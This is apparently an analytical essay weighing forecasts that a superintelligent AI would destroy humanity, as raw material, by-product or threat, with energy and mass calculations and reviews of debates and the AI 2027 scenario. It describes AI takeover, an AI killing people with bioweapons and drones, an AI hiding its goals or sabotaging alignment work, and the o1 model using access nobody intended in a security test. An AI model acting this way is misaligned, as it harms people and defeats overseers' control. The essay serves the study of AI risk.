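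This difficulty mostly goes away when an agent could gain close to absolute power. Almost any agent that Tarsney's theory covers, whether easy or hard to please, would find it attractive to be able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. The exceptions are agents that already expect a very good result without such power, or that would have to give up a great deal to get it. He thinks the argument would predict much less in a world with many rivals of similar strength, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out pleasant alternatives such as a quiet life.

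An agent can also have power in Tarsney's sense without leaving anyone else with less. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. They compete only if they want different things and won't give way. An agent could also want near-total power for a limited purpose, such as protecting one garden for ever. It would then be able to use up the Earth, but having that power would not by itself give it a reason to do so.

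### Goals that can be satisfied

Gallow describes an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Improving its own mind, hoarding resources or taking your body apart would only delay the delivery. Many of the jobs people give to AI similarly end once the person has what they asked for, such as a translation or a repaired program.

*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives MIRI's reply. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some wants have a limit and others don't. A diver whose tank fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on dry land stockpiles oxygen, though the same person may always want more money or a better world. An AI with many goals would be insatiable if even one of them were open-ended, because it could always use more resources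 for that goal. Even an AI that only wanted to paint a certain car red could keep checking that the car was red, like Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips, and could build defences against anyone who might paint it blue.

This is logically correct, but it leaves out how much the AI would gain. Suppose the AI values a red car at 1 and is already 99.9999% sure that the car is red and will stay red. All the matter in the universe could then add at most one-millionth to its score. If it gave human survival no weight, it would still take the Earth for a tiny part of that millionth, as long as the gain outweighed any loss from taking it. But a weight of one-millionth on human survival would be enough to stop it. An AI that valued every joule equally would have to put far more weight on human survival to leave the Earth alone if the Earth made up a large part of what it could get. Yudkowsky and Soares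 call both AIs insatiable despite this difference.

In the essay about sunlight that MIRI published, Yudkowsky argues that if training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred goals, at least one will probably be open-ended, meaning that the AI can always serve it better with a little more energy. He reasons that a goal covering everything the AI knows about the world is simpler than one with extra machinery to limit it in space, time and effort.

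This is plausible, but the same mix of goals might include some concern for people or some dislike of taking what belongs to them. The result would then depend on the relative strength of the goals, which can't be inferred from how many there are.

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI with limited wants could still be deadly. It might be content with one solar system and choose ours. It might kill people to stop them from building a rival, or ruin the planet because its factories start here. These dangers are real enough, but the last two belong to the threat and by-product forecasts, respectively, and neither requires the AI to have any use for human atoms.

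### Would a lazy AI stay lazy?

A different proposal is to build a satisficing AI, which does what is good enough and then stops. Such an AI would not search for the best possible plan, as the argument for disaster assumes it would. Yudkowsky answers that a satisficing AI might build a successor that does search for the best plan.

*Can we just make it lazy?*, another page of the supplement, argues that "satisficing AIs aren't a stable equilibrium", meaning that an AI that does no more work than necessary could turn into, or build, one that does as much as it can. Its example is someone who hates extra work and sees an easy way to create a tireless servant. Creating the servant might be the laziest option. The AI might also cure its own laziness, if that took little effort.

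The argument shows that a good-enough rule allows an AI to build a tireless successor, but not that the AI would build one. If the job is to book a table for dinner, making a phone call takes less effort than designing a new mind. Building a successor is also risky for the lazy AI, because the successor might have the wrong goals and never book the table. An AI that could not reliably pass its goals to another machine would have the same reason to hesitate to build one as people do.

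The argument is stronger for a job like curing cancer. The lazy AI might well save effort by building something that works harder, especially if it had already worked out how to give another machine the right goals. Developers could also tell it not to build other AIs, and train it to avoid large side effects. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* predicts that such training would be a superficial fix that failed as the AI became clever enough to do the hardest jobs. The prediction rests mainly on a lesson from past theoretical work, that "push on reality in this direction" is a simpler and more stable way to plan than "push, but not too hard, and don't build anything that pushes harder". This forecast about how training works may be right, but nobody has trained a system capable enough to test it.

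### Would companies want a lazy AI?

Yudkowsky also argues that companies would keep building AIs even if one turned out to want very little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he says, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped trying, Meta or some start-up would carry on. He compares this to how many people stop working once they have a million dollars, but some, like Elon Musk, keep going.

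There is good reason to expect hard-working AI, because companies want systems that keep trying when a problem is hard, check their own work, and look for another way when the first one fails. But working hard on a task is different from having a goal with no end. A customer who asks for a repaired program wants the AI to keep working until the program is fixed and then stop. The customer would not want to pay for computers rented all night to make the program a little more reliable.

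Yudkowsky's own example of tenacity, the chess program Stockfish, illustrates the difference. Stockfish contests every pawn, and he says no equally simple version would play as well but let its opponent keep one. It has never tried to obtain a faster computer, because it evaluates only chess positions. Omohundro's chess robot was dangerous because it could also reason about the rest of the world.

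However, companies are starting to sell AI for work with no natural end, such as running a business or making scientific discoveries. A system that treated profit or discovery as its own goal would be much closer to what premise 3 describes, and competition might encourage companies to build one even if each would prefer its rivals to hold back. So the commercial argument is weak for an AI that fetches milk but considerably stronger for one that runs a company for years.

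MIRI adds that people often underestimate how much someone would do with enough power. A friend with no ambitions might still accept a genie's offer to wipe out malaria without side effects. His modest life is poor evidence of what he would do with great power, because he has never had it. The same caution applies to a well-behaved AI that has only had small jobs.

### Pinker and Alexander

The best-known recent quarrel about this began in September 2026, when the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined and instead wrote *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), in which he called most doom scenarios preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser that consumes our bodies as raw materials".

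ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* carries an excerpt that gives Pinker's reasons more fully. He argues that a system would be "artificially stupid" if it pursued one goal, such as making paperclips, and ignored every other, such as not turning people into paperclips. In his view, no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power. He also thinks that fear of a takeover confuses intelligence with a will to power, two traits that occur together in humans only by coincidence.

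He also argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals through people to AI. He adds that such a system can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied on 6 October that his case doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that AI will at some point exceed people. He accepted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no reason to think it will do so just before the human level. He also reminded Pinker of their 2022 debate about models that could not add one trophy to two, in which Alexander expected larger models to get past such mistakes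 and Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 did the sum easily, and by 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

Alexander adds that skills do tend to go together. In people, and apparently in rats, primates and birds too, individuals or species that do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best forecasts of political events, often without special training in those skills.

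Alexander has the much stronger argument about how capable AI will become. But his reply supports premise 1, that AI could overpower people, and does little to support premise 3, because an AI could surpass people at everything and still want nothing beyond the next quart of milk.

Pinker is right that intelligence doesn't bring a will to power with it, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also holds that intelligence brings no particular desire. Pinker needs to answer the claim that power would be useful to an intelligent system with almost any ambitious goal, just as staying switched on is useful to the machine at the fork. Calling a paperclip maximiser stupid doesn't change what it could do. His stronger objection is that nobody would build such a machine and give it power. In Bostrom's example, a team builds one by mistake, so the disagreement is about how likely that mistake is and how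 far it could go before anyone noticed.

Pinker returned to the subject in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). It opens with the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025. In that ending, a superintelligence covers prairies and ice caps with factories and solar panels, then kills everyone because people have become too much of an impediment. It does not use their bodies as raw material, so Pinker could be right that such a use is preposterous without having answered Alexander's own scenario, which is closer to the by-product and threat forecasts. But that scenario also needs premise 3, because an AI with modest goals would not have covered the prairies.

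In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) writes that Alexander and Pinker agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that they disagree only about the nature of the machine.

### What present systems show

The AIs that come closest to seeking resources without limit are very simple ones. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests, treating a means as an end. Another agent learned to chop down trees where there were many of them, and kept chopping when its surroundings changed, until it had caused deforestation.

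Thorstad doubts that systems with much broader training will make such crude mistakes. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI chatbot, to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, a scenario the computer scientist Stuart Russell once used as a warning. The chatbot said it would not, because its aim would be to save lives, not to do harm.

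This answer is evidence that the chatbot did not take the instruction literally, although many older thought experiments assumed a machine would. It is weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it had a long task and the means to carry out its plans, because an AI, like a person, can understand a moral rule without acting on it.

Yudkowsky cites what AI models do as evidence. OpenAI once gave an early version of its o1 model a security exercise that required it to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. The program wasn't running because of a fault in the test, so the exercise should have been impossible. The model found an unintended way to start the program and got the answer. According to MIRI's essay, nobody had set out to make o1 tenacious in this way. OpenAI had rewarded it for solving hard problems, and noticing errors and trying other routes helped it solve them.

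The o1 exercise supports part of the case for worry. The model used access that nobody had meant it to have, because the access helped with the task. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of behaviour.

But the task called for only one hidden answer. Evidence of an open-ended goal would be, for example, an agent that got full marks and then went on gathering computers, money or access that no task called for. The exercise shows that a model may take a route to its goal that nobody intended, but not whether it would seek more resources after reaching that goal. The same behaviour could come from an open-ended goal, such as scoring well on every test for ever, or from a limited one, such as passing this test.

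*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* builds a proposal on this difference. An AI may have wants that its developers did not intend but can easily meet. The essay compares these to hunger, which isn't a noble motive but is compatible with being a good person. Hunger becomes dangerous mainly when someone has to steal to eat. Similarly, if an AI can satisfy a want only by getting around its developers' controls, it has a reason to get around them. Developers could remove that reason by meeting the want directly, but not if the want had no limit.

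A goal that always calls for more resources might also be hard to detect. It may have no visible effect in a weak system, which has no opportunity to gain much, and a clever system would have a reason to hide it. One modest test would be to give an agent a task with a clear end and more money than it needs, and see what it does with the rest.

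## How much would it gain from human bodies, the biosphere and the Earth?

Premise 4 of the raw-material forecast is that using human bodies, or the things people live on, would give the AI a net gain. The size of that gain matters only if the AI cares about people at least slightly. The calculations below are rough, and several inputs could be wrong by a factor of two, but errors of that size hardly matter when the quantities differ by factors of thousands or billions.

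### The sunlight that reaches the Earth

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. By the time its light has travelled 1.5 × 10¹¹ metres to the Earth, it has spread over a sphere of that radius. The Earth catches only what falls on a disc with a radius of 6.4 × 10⁶ metres. Its share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

πR² / 4πd² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰

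MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives a consistent figure for the fraction of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts. Multiplying that fraction by the Sun's output gives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, a useful comparison for everything else on the planet.

Eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of that sunlight. According to Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, the world used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. That is an average of 20 terawatts, still only about one part in 8,000 of the sunlight.

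### Human bodies

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), a census of all living matter, uses an average weight of 50 kg per person, including children. Eight billion people therefore weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kg. The Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴ kg, so human bodies make up about one part in 15 trillion of it. An AI could get the same mass from a cube of rock about 530 metres on a side.

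An AI might want carbon more than silicon or iron, and rock contains little of it. But Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all human bodies together contain only 60 million tonnes of carbon. Burning fossil fuels adds about ten billion tonnes to the air every year, so an AI that could extract carbon from the air would get as much from about two days of these emissions as from all human bodies.

Bodies also contain chemical energy. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* adds up the energy in the fat and protein of a 66 kg man and gets 143,771 kilocalories, which is about 600 megajoules, or 9.1 megajoules per kilogram. If the same figure per kilogram holds for everyone, humanity contains about 3.7 × 10¹⁸ joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 21 seconds. The nutrition paper *Dietary Energy Partition* gives similar totals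 of 614 megajoules for a man and 487 for a woman, but counts only about a fifth of the body's protein. Burning everything would therefore yield somewhat more, but still less than the Earth receives from the Sun in a minute.

A person using 100 watts consumes as much energy in about 53 days as their body contains. After that, an AI that wanted that energy would have gained more by no longer feeding people than by burning their bodies.

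### The biosphere

Bar-On and colleagues estimate that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, 450 billion of them in plants. They think the total is right to within a factor of 1.7. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) uses a conversion of 35 billion joules per tonne of carbon in living matter. At that rate, all living things hold 1.9 × 10²² joules, about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth in 31 hours.

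In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares estimated that a square metre of biosphere holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight. For the planet as a whole, the ratio is only 1.3, because the sea covers 71% of the surface but holds about 1% of the living carbon. An average square metre of land holds about 1.1 × 10⁸ joules, roughly four times the daily sunlight above the atmosphere. Clouds and air block nearly half of that light, so the ratio at ground level is about seven. Soares's figure is somewhat high for average land and too low for a dense forest.

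The energy stored in the biosphere, equal to about 31 hours of the sunlight reaching Earth, would be worth very little to an AI that already had collectors around the Sun. It would be worth much more to a young AI industry that used as much power as the world does now, since it would last about 30 years. But that industry could also use fossil fuel, which lies in concentrated deposits. Schramski and colleagues estimate that people could still recover up to 40 × 10²¹ joules of it, about twice the energy in the biosphere.

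An AI could get more energy from the land under plants than from the plants themselves. New plant growth stores about 2 × 10²¹ joules a year, less than a thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An ordinary solar panel turns about a fifth of the light it receives into electricity. In about five weeks, a panel on average land would produce as much energy as the plants it replaced would release as fuel, and it would keep producing power for decades. An AI that cleared forests and farms would probably do so to free up the land.

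### When a Dyson swarm would cut off the light

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation could build a Dyson swarm from the planet Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. They use the power to mine the planet, make solar collectors and launch them into orbit around the Sun. The new collectors beam power back, which allows faster mining.

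The calculation assumes that a third of the sunlight the collectors catch reaches Mercury as usable power, and that a tenth of this power is used to lift material off the planet. It also assumes that half of the material is suitable for collectors, and that building them and moving them into place takes five years. On these assumptions, Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, and it loses most of its mass in the last four years.

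Earth would lose its sunlight later than that, because of the five-year lag. The collectors made from the last and largest loads would arrive between about year 32 and year 36. People would hardly notice any dimming before then, but by about year 36 the collectors would completely surround the Sun.

The timetable depends heavily on the lag. If it were six months, the machines would use up Mercury in about five years under the same assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg think the other details matter little, because growth of this kind makes up for a slow start. Their assumption that machines can do all of this without human help matters a great deal. They treat such automation as plausible over the next few millennia, not as nearly ready.

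Soares's prediction that the Earth would then freeze may be too simple. In this design, two-thirds of the light the collectors catch becomes waste heat, and some of that heat would reach the Earth as infrared. The planet would therefore stay warmer than if the Sun had gone out, but crops can't grow on infrared, so people would starve unless they had another source of food.

### The price of a gap

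MIRI's figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion is the share of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. A simple hole in the swarm would give up more light than that, because the Sun is about 109 times as wide as the Earth and light reaches the Earth from the Sun's whole face. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the hole would need a radius of about 430,000 km to let all of that light through, and most of the light passing through would miss the Earth. The AI would lose about one part in 70,000 of the Sun's output, some 30,000 times MIRI's figure.

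The hole would also have to move with the Earth, so the collectors would need to steer around it or fold up as they crossed. But an AI could put more collectors further out to catch nearly all of the light that passed through the hole and missed the Earth. MIRI's figure is therefore about right for a careful design, and even a simple hole without the extra collectors would lose little sunlight.

A swarm beyond the Earth's orbit would not block the Earth's sunlight, but it would send heat back towards the Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, found that life on Earth could persist only if the sphere extended beyond the Earth's orbit, and that even then the planet would warm. A partial sphere a little over twice as far from the Sun as the Earth is would supply 4% of the Sun's power, more than 700 billion times what the world uses now, and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C.

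### The planet itself

To take the Earth apart, an AI would have to lift every piece of it away against the pull of the rest. For a ball of even density, the energy required is

(3/5) × GM² / R ≈ 2.2 × 10³² joules

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Earth's mass and R is its radius. That is about a week of the Sun's full output. The true figure is slightly higher because the Earth is densest at its centre. With the losses that Armstrong and Sandberg assume for Mercury, it would take about seven months of the Sun's output.

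These figures are amounts of energy, and the work would take longer than they imply. If machines delivered the Sun's whole output to the Earth, they would vaporise whatever they were trying to mine.

Mining the Earth would also take more energy per kilogram than mining Mercury, about 37 megajoules compared with 5.5, so a sensible AI would start with Mercury. But Mercury has only one-eighteenth of the Earth's mass, and the main asteroid belt has less than a thousandth. The Earth holds about half of the mass of the four rocky planets. An AI that wanted as much nearby rock and metal as it could get would therefore have reason to mine the Earth as well as the asteroids.

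*On Eating the Sun* argues that a very advanced AI would want the Sun, which contains the vast majority of the matter within four light-years. It predicts that AI will turn at least half of the Sun into machines and fuel within 10,000 years. The Earth has only about three-millionths of the Sun's mass, so an AI that could mine the Sun would give up very little material by sparing the Earth. Before it could do that, the Earth would be one of the largest sources of material within reach.

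### How much power the Earth can take

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Human waste heat now averages 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, far less than the warming effect of greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam asked what would happen if it kept growing. In their model the Earth warms until it radiates away as much energy as it takes in. With the values they use for the Earth, the warming is

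ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

where Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre, 238 is the sunlight the Earth absorbs per square metre, and 288 is its present average temperature in kelvin, equal to about 15 °C. The table applies the formula to three levels of warming that they discuss.

| Warming | Likely effect | Power use compared with 2022 | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 °C | Ecosystems may collapse around the world | About 500 times | 9 |
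| 12 °C | Large areas become too hot for people | About 1,050 times | 10 |
| 42 °C | The Earth starts to lose its water | About 4,300 times | 12 |

At 2% growth a year, roughly the average since 1800, ten doublings of power use would take about 350 years. If AI-run industry doubled its power use every year, ten doublings would take ten years, and the step from 6 °C to 12 °C would take about one year. The oceans would delay the warming by some years, but Balbi and Lingam think the formula underestimates the final temperature because it leaves out other changes to the climate.

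The formula applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels and power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they use light that would mostly have warmed the Earth anyway. But ordinary panels on every square metre of land would supply only about 270 times the energy the world uses now. An AI that relied on them would run out of land after energy use had doubled about eight times, and panels would cover the farmland before that.

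Redwood Research mentions boiling the oceans. That would take about 3.5 × 10²⁷ joules, as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in some 600 years, so an AI could do it quickly only with another source of power. People would die of heat or hunger long before the oceans boiled. Machines can work at temperatures that kill people, so an AI's need to keep its equipment cool would not necessarily protect anyone.

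### What it would cost to wait

An AI could avoid most of this damage by limiting its industry on Earth and moving the rest into space. Redwood Research guesses that keeping people alive would slow the AI's expansion by less than a month, and thinks the delay would very likely be under a year. In his reply to Soares, Christiano also thought the delay would be "more like a month than a year". He estimated the total gain from killing people at between a trillionth and a billionth of the AI's resources.

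Armstrong and Sandberg's work makes it possible to check whether these two guesses fit together. They calculate that probes launched now at 99% of the speed of light could reach about four billion bright galaxies, the furthest of them some 13 billion light-years away. Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay shortens that reach by about one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the share lost is about

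3 × 1 / 13,000,000,000 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that launched its probes a year later would therefore lose about one galaxy out of four billion. With a month's delay, it would lose about two parts in 100 billion, which is within Christiano's range. If burning the biosphere let it launch 31 hours earlier, it would gain about one part in a trillion.

The estimate of a month is much less certain. An AI that held the Earth's warming to 3 °C instead of letting it reach 42 °C would give up about four doublings of power on Earth. Those would take a month if industry doubled every week, but nearly three years if it doubled every eight months or so, like Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm. The real delay would be shorter if industry in space kept growing in the meantime. But even a three-year delay would lose the AI less than one part in a billion.

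Redwood Research adds that an AI could wreck the Earth and keep people alive in a shelter, which would take fewer resources than preserving the planet. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only about one part in a trillion of the AI's resources.

All of this assumes that one AI, or a group that cooperates, has already won. If two equally strong AIs are competing and each doubles its industry every month, one that pauses for a month ends up with a third of the total instead of half, so it loses a sixth of everything the two own. Christiano thinks such a conflict is the most likely reason people would die after a takeover.

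| Quantity | Amount | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Matter in human bodies | 4 × 10¹¹ kg | One part in 15 trillion of the Earth's mass |
| Chemical energy in human bodies | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ J | 21 seconds of the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
| Chemical energy in the biosphere | 1.9 × 10²² J | 31 hours of that sunlight |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output |
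| Matter in the Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | About half the mass of the four rocky planets |
| Energy needed to take the Earth apart | 2.2 × 10³² J | About a week of the Sun's output |
| Waste heat that would warm the Earth by 12 °C | 2 × 10¹⁶ W | About 1,000 times the world's power use in 2022 |
| A month's delay in launching probes | About a twelfth of a galaxy | Two parts in 100 billion of the galaxies within reach |

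### Raw material, by-product or threat?

On these numbers, the by-product forecast looks more likely, mainly because of timing. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm has to double about 55 times before it covers the Sun. Power use on Earth would have to double only ten times from its present level to make large areas too hot for people. At one doubling every eight months, that would take less than seven years, whereas the swarm would take more than 30 to block the sunlight. Christiano reached the same view without these calculations, writing that climate damage from rapid industrialisation is much more important than a Dyson sphere, and easier to believe.

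The raw-material forecast is very weak for human bodies. It is much stronger for land, sunlight and the rock of the Earth. An AI that covered the world's farmland with solar panels would fit it well. In practice, this would be hard to tell apart from the forecast that people die as a side effect, since the same expansion would take people's land and overheat what was left.

Whether an AI would kill people because they threaten it depends on how much of its resources it would need to guard against them. Christiano thinks a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself almost perfectly safe from humanity with far less than a trillionth of its resources. A newly built AI with a few data centres could not protect itself with so small a share, and might kill people to survive long before it needed their land.

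## Could an AI physically carry this out?

An AI that killed everyone while it had only a few data centres would not last long, because people run the power stations, replace the broken chips and drive the lorries that deliver new ones. Killing people and surviving without them therefore require different abilities, and taking the planet apart is harder than either.

To defeat humanity, an AI has to gain control and keep it. It might not need robots for that, because if it controlled enough money, communications and weapons, it could get people to do its physical work. To run an industry without human workers, it needs machines that can do every job its survival depends on, including repairing each other. To convert matter on the scale of a planet, it needs machines that repeatedly build copies of themselves from local material, and enough energy to power them.

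An AI could become able to take over years before robots could replace human workers. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Robots could hardly replace the world's workers that soon, so an AI that took over on this schedule would have a strong reason to keep people alive and working, at least for a while.

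### How hard is it to kill everyone?

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined whether AI could cause human extinction in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). Michael Vermeer, one of the researchers, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem to him more tangible concerns than AI doom. His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and spread out, and then tried to disprove it. According to The Sociable, the three routes they examined were nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering, or deliberate damage to the climate.

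RAND researchers could not rule out an AI causing human extinction, but they found that it would be extremely difficult. According to ConsumerAffairs' summary of the results, *RAND Scientist*, nuclear war and climate change are unlikely to kill everyone, and pandemics are a bigger threat. Much of the difficulty would be in killing the last survivors.

According to RAND, an AI would need to aim to cause human extinction and to control physical systems that could bring it about. It would also need to get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and to keep working without them once society collapsed, because it would still have to deal with survivors.

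The need for a deliberate aim applies to the threat forecast but not to the by-product forecast. An industry that overheated the planet would kill even people on remote islands, without anyone planning it. The study also mostly concerns attacks on a world that people still run, whereas an AI that had already taken over could spend decades killing the survivors. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence against a sudden extinction, but much weaker evidence against a slow one after a takeover.

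### An industry without workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast a fully automated industry could grow. He used US government tables that show what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity that goes into aluminium and the aluminium that goes into aircraft, and what machines and buildings each industry owns. He assumed that robots and computer chips did all the work, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand by building more of itself. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction delays.

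Today's economy grows much more slowly, partly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. They have little reason to build many more factories, since there would be nobody to staff them. Robots would remove that limit, and they could be cheap. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. Binder assumes AI that can do the mental work people do, but no superintelligence and no other new technology.

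If AGI arrived today, the first few years of expansion would be slow because there are few robots and not many of the machine tools needed to build them. Binder thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. If the world's total power use followed the same path and then doubled every year, it would complete ten doublings in about 14 years, enough to make large areas too hot for people.

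Better technology could shorten this, but energy sets one limit, because a solar panel has to produce as much energy as it took to build before it has supplied enough to build another. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power*, from Binder's series on the subject, gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and yields 10 megajoules a day. Even with very capable robots, an economy running on such panels would need at least ten days to replace the energy it had put into them.

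Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* forecasts three stages of growth, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs robot factories, and finally uses nanotechnology. By the end, the amount of physical labour might double in days or weeks. The first stage needs no robots. Forethought guesses that AI direction alone could raise physical output about tenfold, because each worker would produce twice as much, organisations would run three times better, and twice as many people would do manual work.

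Binder reports that current robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, and that language models can operate robot arms and fly drones. He argues that hardware is not the obstacle. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them, so a machine can do skilled work if something competent controls it. This is a good reason to think that an AI able to do every desk job could also do most manual jobs. But Binder also writes that current systems are not close to AGI, and that he has tried to automate his own job and failed. The person who posted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder to a forum thought Binder's analyses show that such an explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

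An AI that wanted to survive without people would also need robots that could do more than most jobs. Binder argues that if machines could do all but one task in 20, the people freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one, so production could still grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That works only while people are alive. Without them, a single repair that no machine could do might eventually shut down a chip factory and everything that relied on it, though spare parts would delay this. However, the AI could abandon farms, hospitals and shops, so it would have far fewer jobs to fill than people do now.

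### How people die in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) takes account of this dependence on workers. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Kokotajlo and his colleagues tried to predict as accurately as they could, although they called the task impossible.

In the "race" ending, the United States is too worried about losing to China to slow down. AI surpasses people at every task during 2027, and the government wants it deployed everywhere, so the AI easily arranges this. The summary of *AI 2027* says "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways." The country then uses the AI to industrialise and build robots. In mid-2030, once there are enough robots, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the few who remain. It keeps building and launches self-copying probes into space.

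The AI kills people because they are in the way of its factories and solar panels. It has no use for their bodies as material. Robots scan the brains of the dead, but the scans only copy information.

Its timetable is hard to reconcile with Binder's figures. Only two and a half years pass between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2030, and he estimates that even electricity generation would not have doubled by then. The AI would have to replace human workers with a small industry, or invent and build much better technology very quickly. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that Kokotajlo has since moved his dates later, and quotes an expert on the "enormous inertia in the real world" that would slow any such change.

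In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that only the attacker in this story has superhuman AI. He thinks a biological attack would be much less certain to succeed if the defenders had it too. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them.

In the comments under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that in the race ending nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Some academics or a minor company might work out how in 2028, but by then it would be too late, and the leading AI might sabotage their work. More AI does not help the defenders if all of it is misaligned and willing to cooperate with the attacker. If even some of it is loyal, Buterin is probably right that the attack would be much harder. They disagree more about whether researchers will solve alignment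 in time than about biology.

### Supply chains and chessboards

Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, makes a broader objection in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*. He has always assumed that machines could surpass the best humans, but he complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to how an AI comes to have the wrong goals, and then two or three vague paragraphs to how it kills everyone. His main example is *AI 2027*.

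Kaveh thinks these scenarios treat the physical world as if it were a computer to be hacked. A program can copy itself in seconds, but a machine civilisation needs a lot of material from all over the world, and moving it takes a long time. A coordinated attack on every continent would also need preparations that somebody would probably notice.

Kaveh also rejects a common analogy with chess. A beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves the grandmaster will play, and people often argue that humanity could be just as sure of losing to a superintelligence. Kaveh argues that friction and shortages of material limit intelligence in ways that have no equivalent in chess, where players never have to wait for supplies.

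Kaveh has the stronger argument about 2030. Binder's tables include freight and everything else industries buy, and they still imply that total output would take several years to double. But the same figures count against the "Probably Ever" in Kaveh's title. Even if slow hauling and construction meant that industry doubled only every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold in 20 years. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so Binder expects that even large increases in its cost would slow growth only a little. Oil would run short, but solar and nuclear power could replace it. These physical bottlenecks are a reason to expect a delay of years or decades.

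Kaveh's point about secrecy is strong when the AI has to prepare in hiding, but weaker when people already trust it. In *AI 2027*, for example, the factories are built openly and the government supports the AI. Someone would still have to notice the preparations for the attack itself and be able to stop it.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave a different group of sceptics an answer that also applies to objections of this kind. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in the next two to ten years, and will end up capable enough to make calculations about what it can't do "moot". That may be true of calculations that assume today's methods, but it can't be true of all of them, because an AI that found a much better way of making steel would still need iron and energy.

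Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, treats this level of ability as a separate milestone. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines a gap between AGI and an AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year if it controlled resources such as laboratories and factories. That condition matters because Kaveh is partly asking how an AI would get the factories.

### Machines that copy themselves

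Converting a planet with ordinary factories would be slow. Drexler's self-copying machines, each about the size of a bacterium, might be much faster if anyone could build them.

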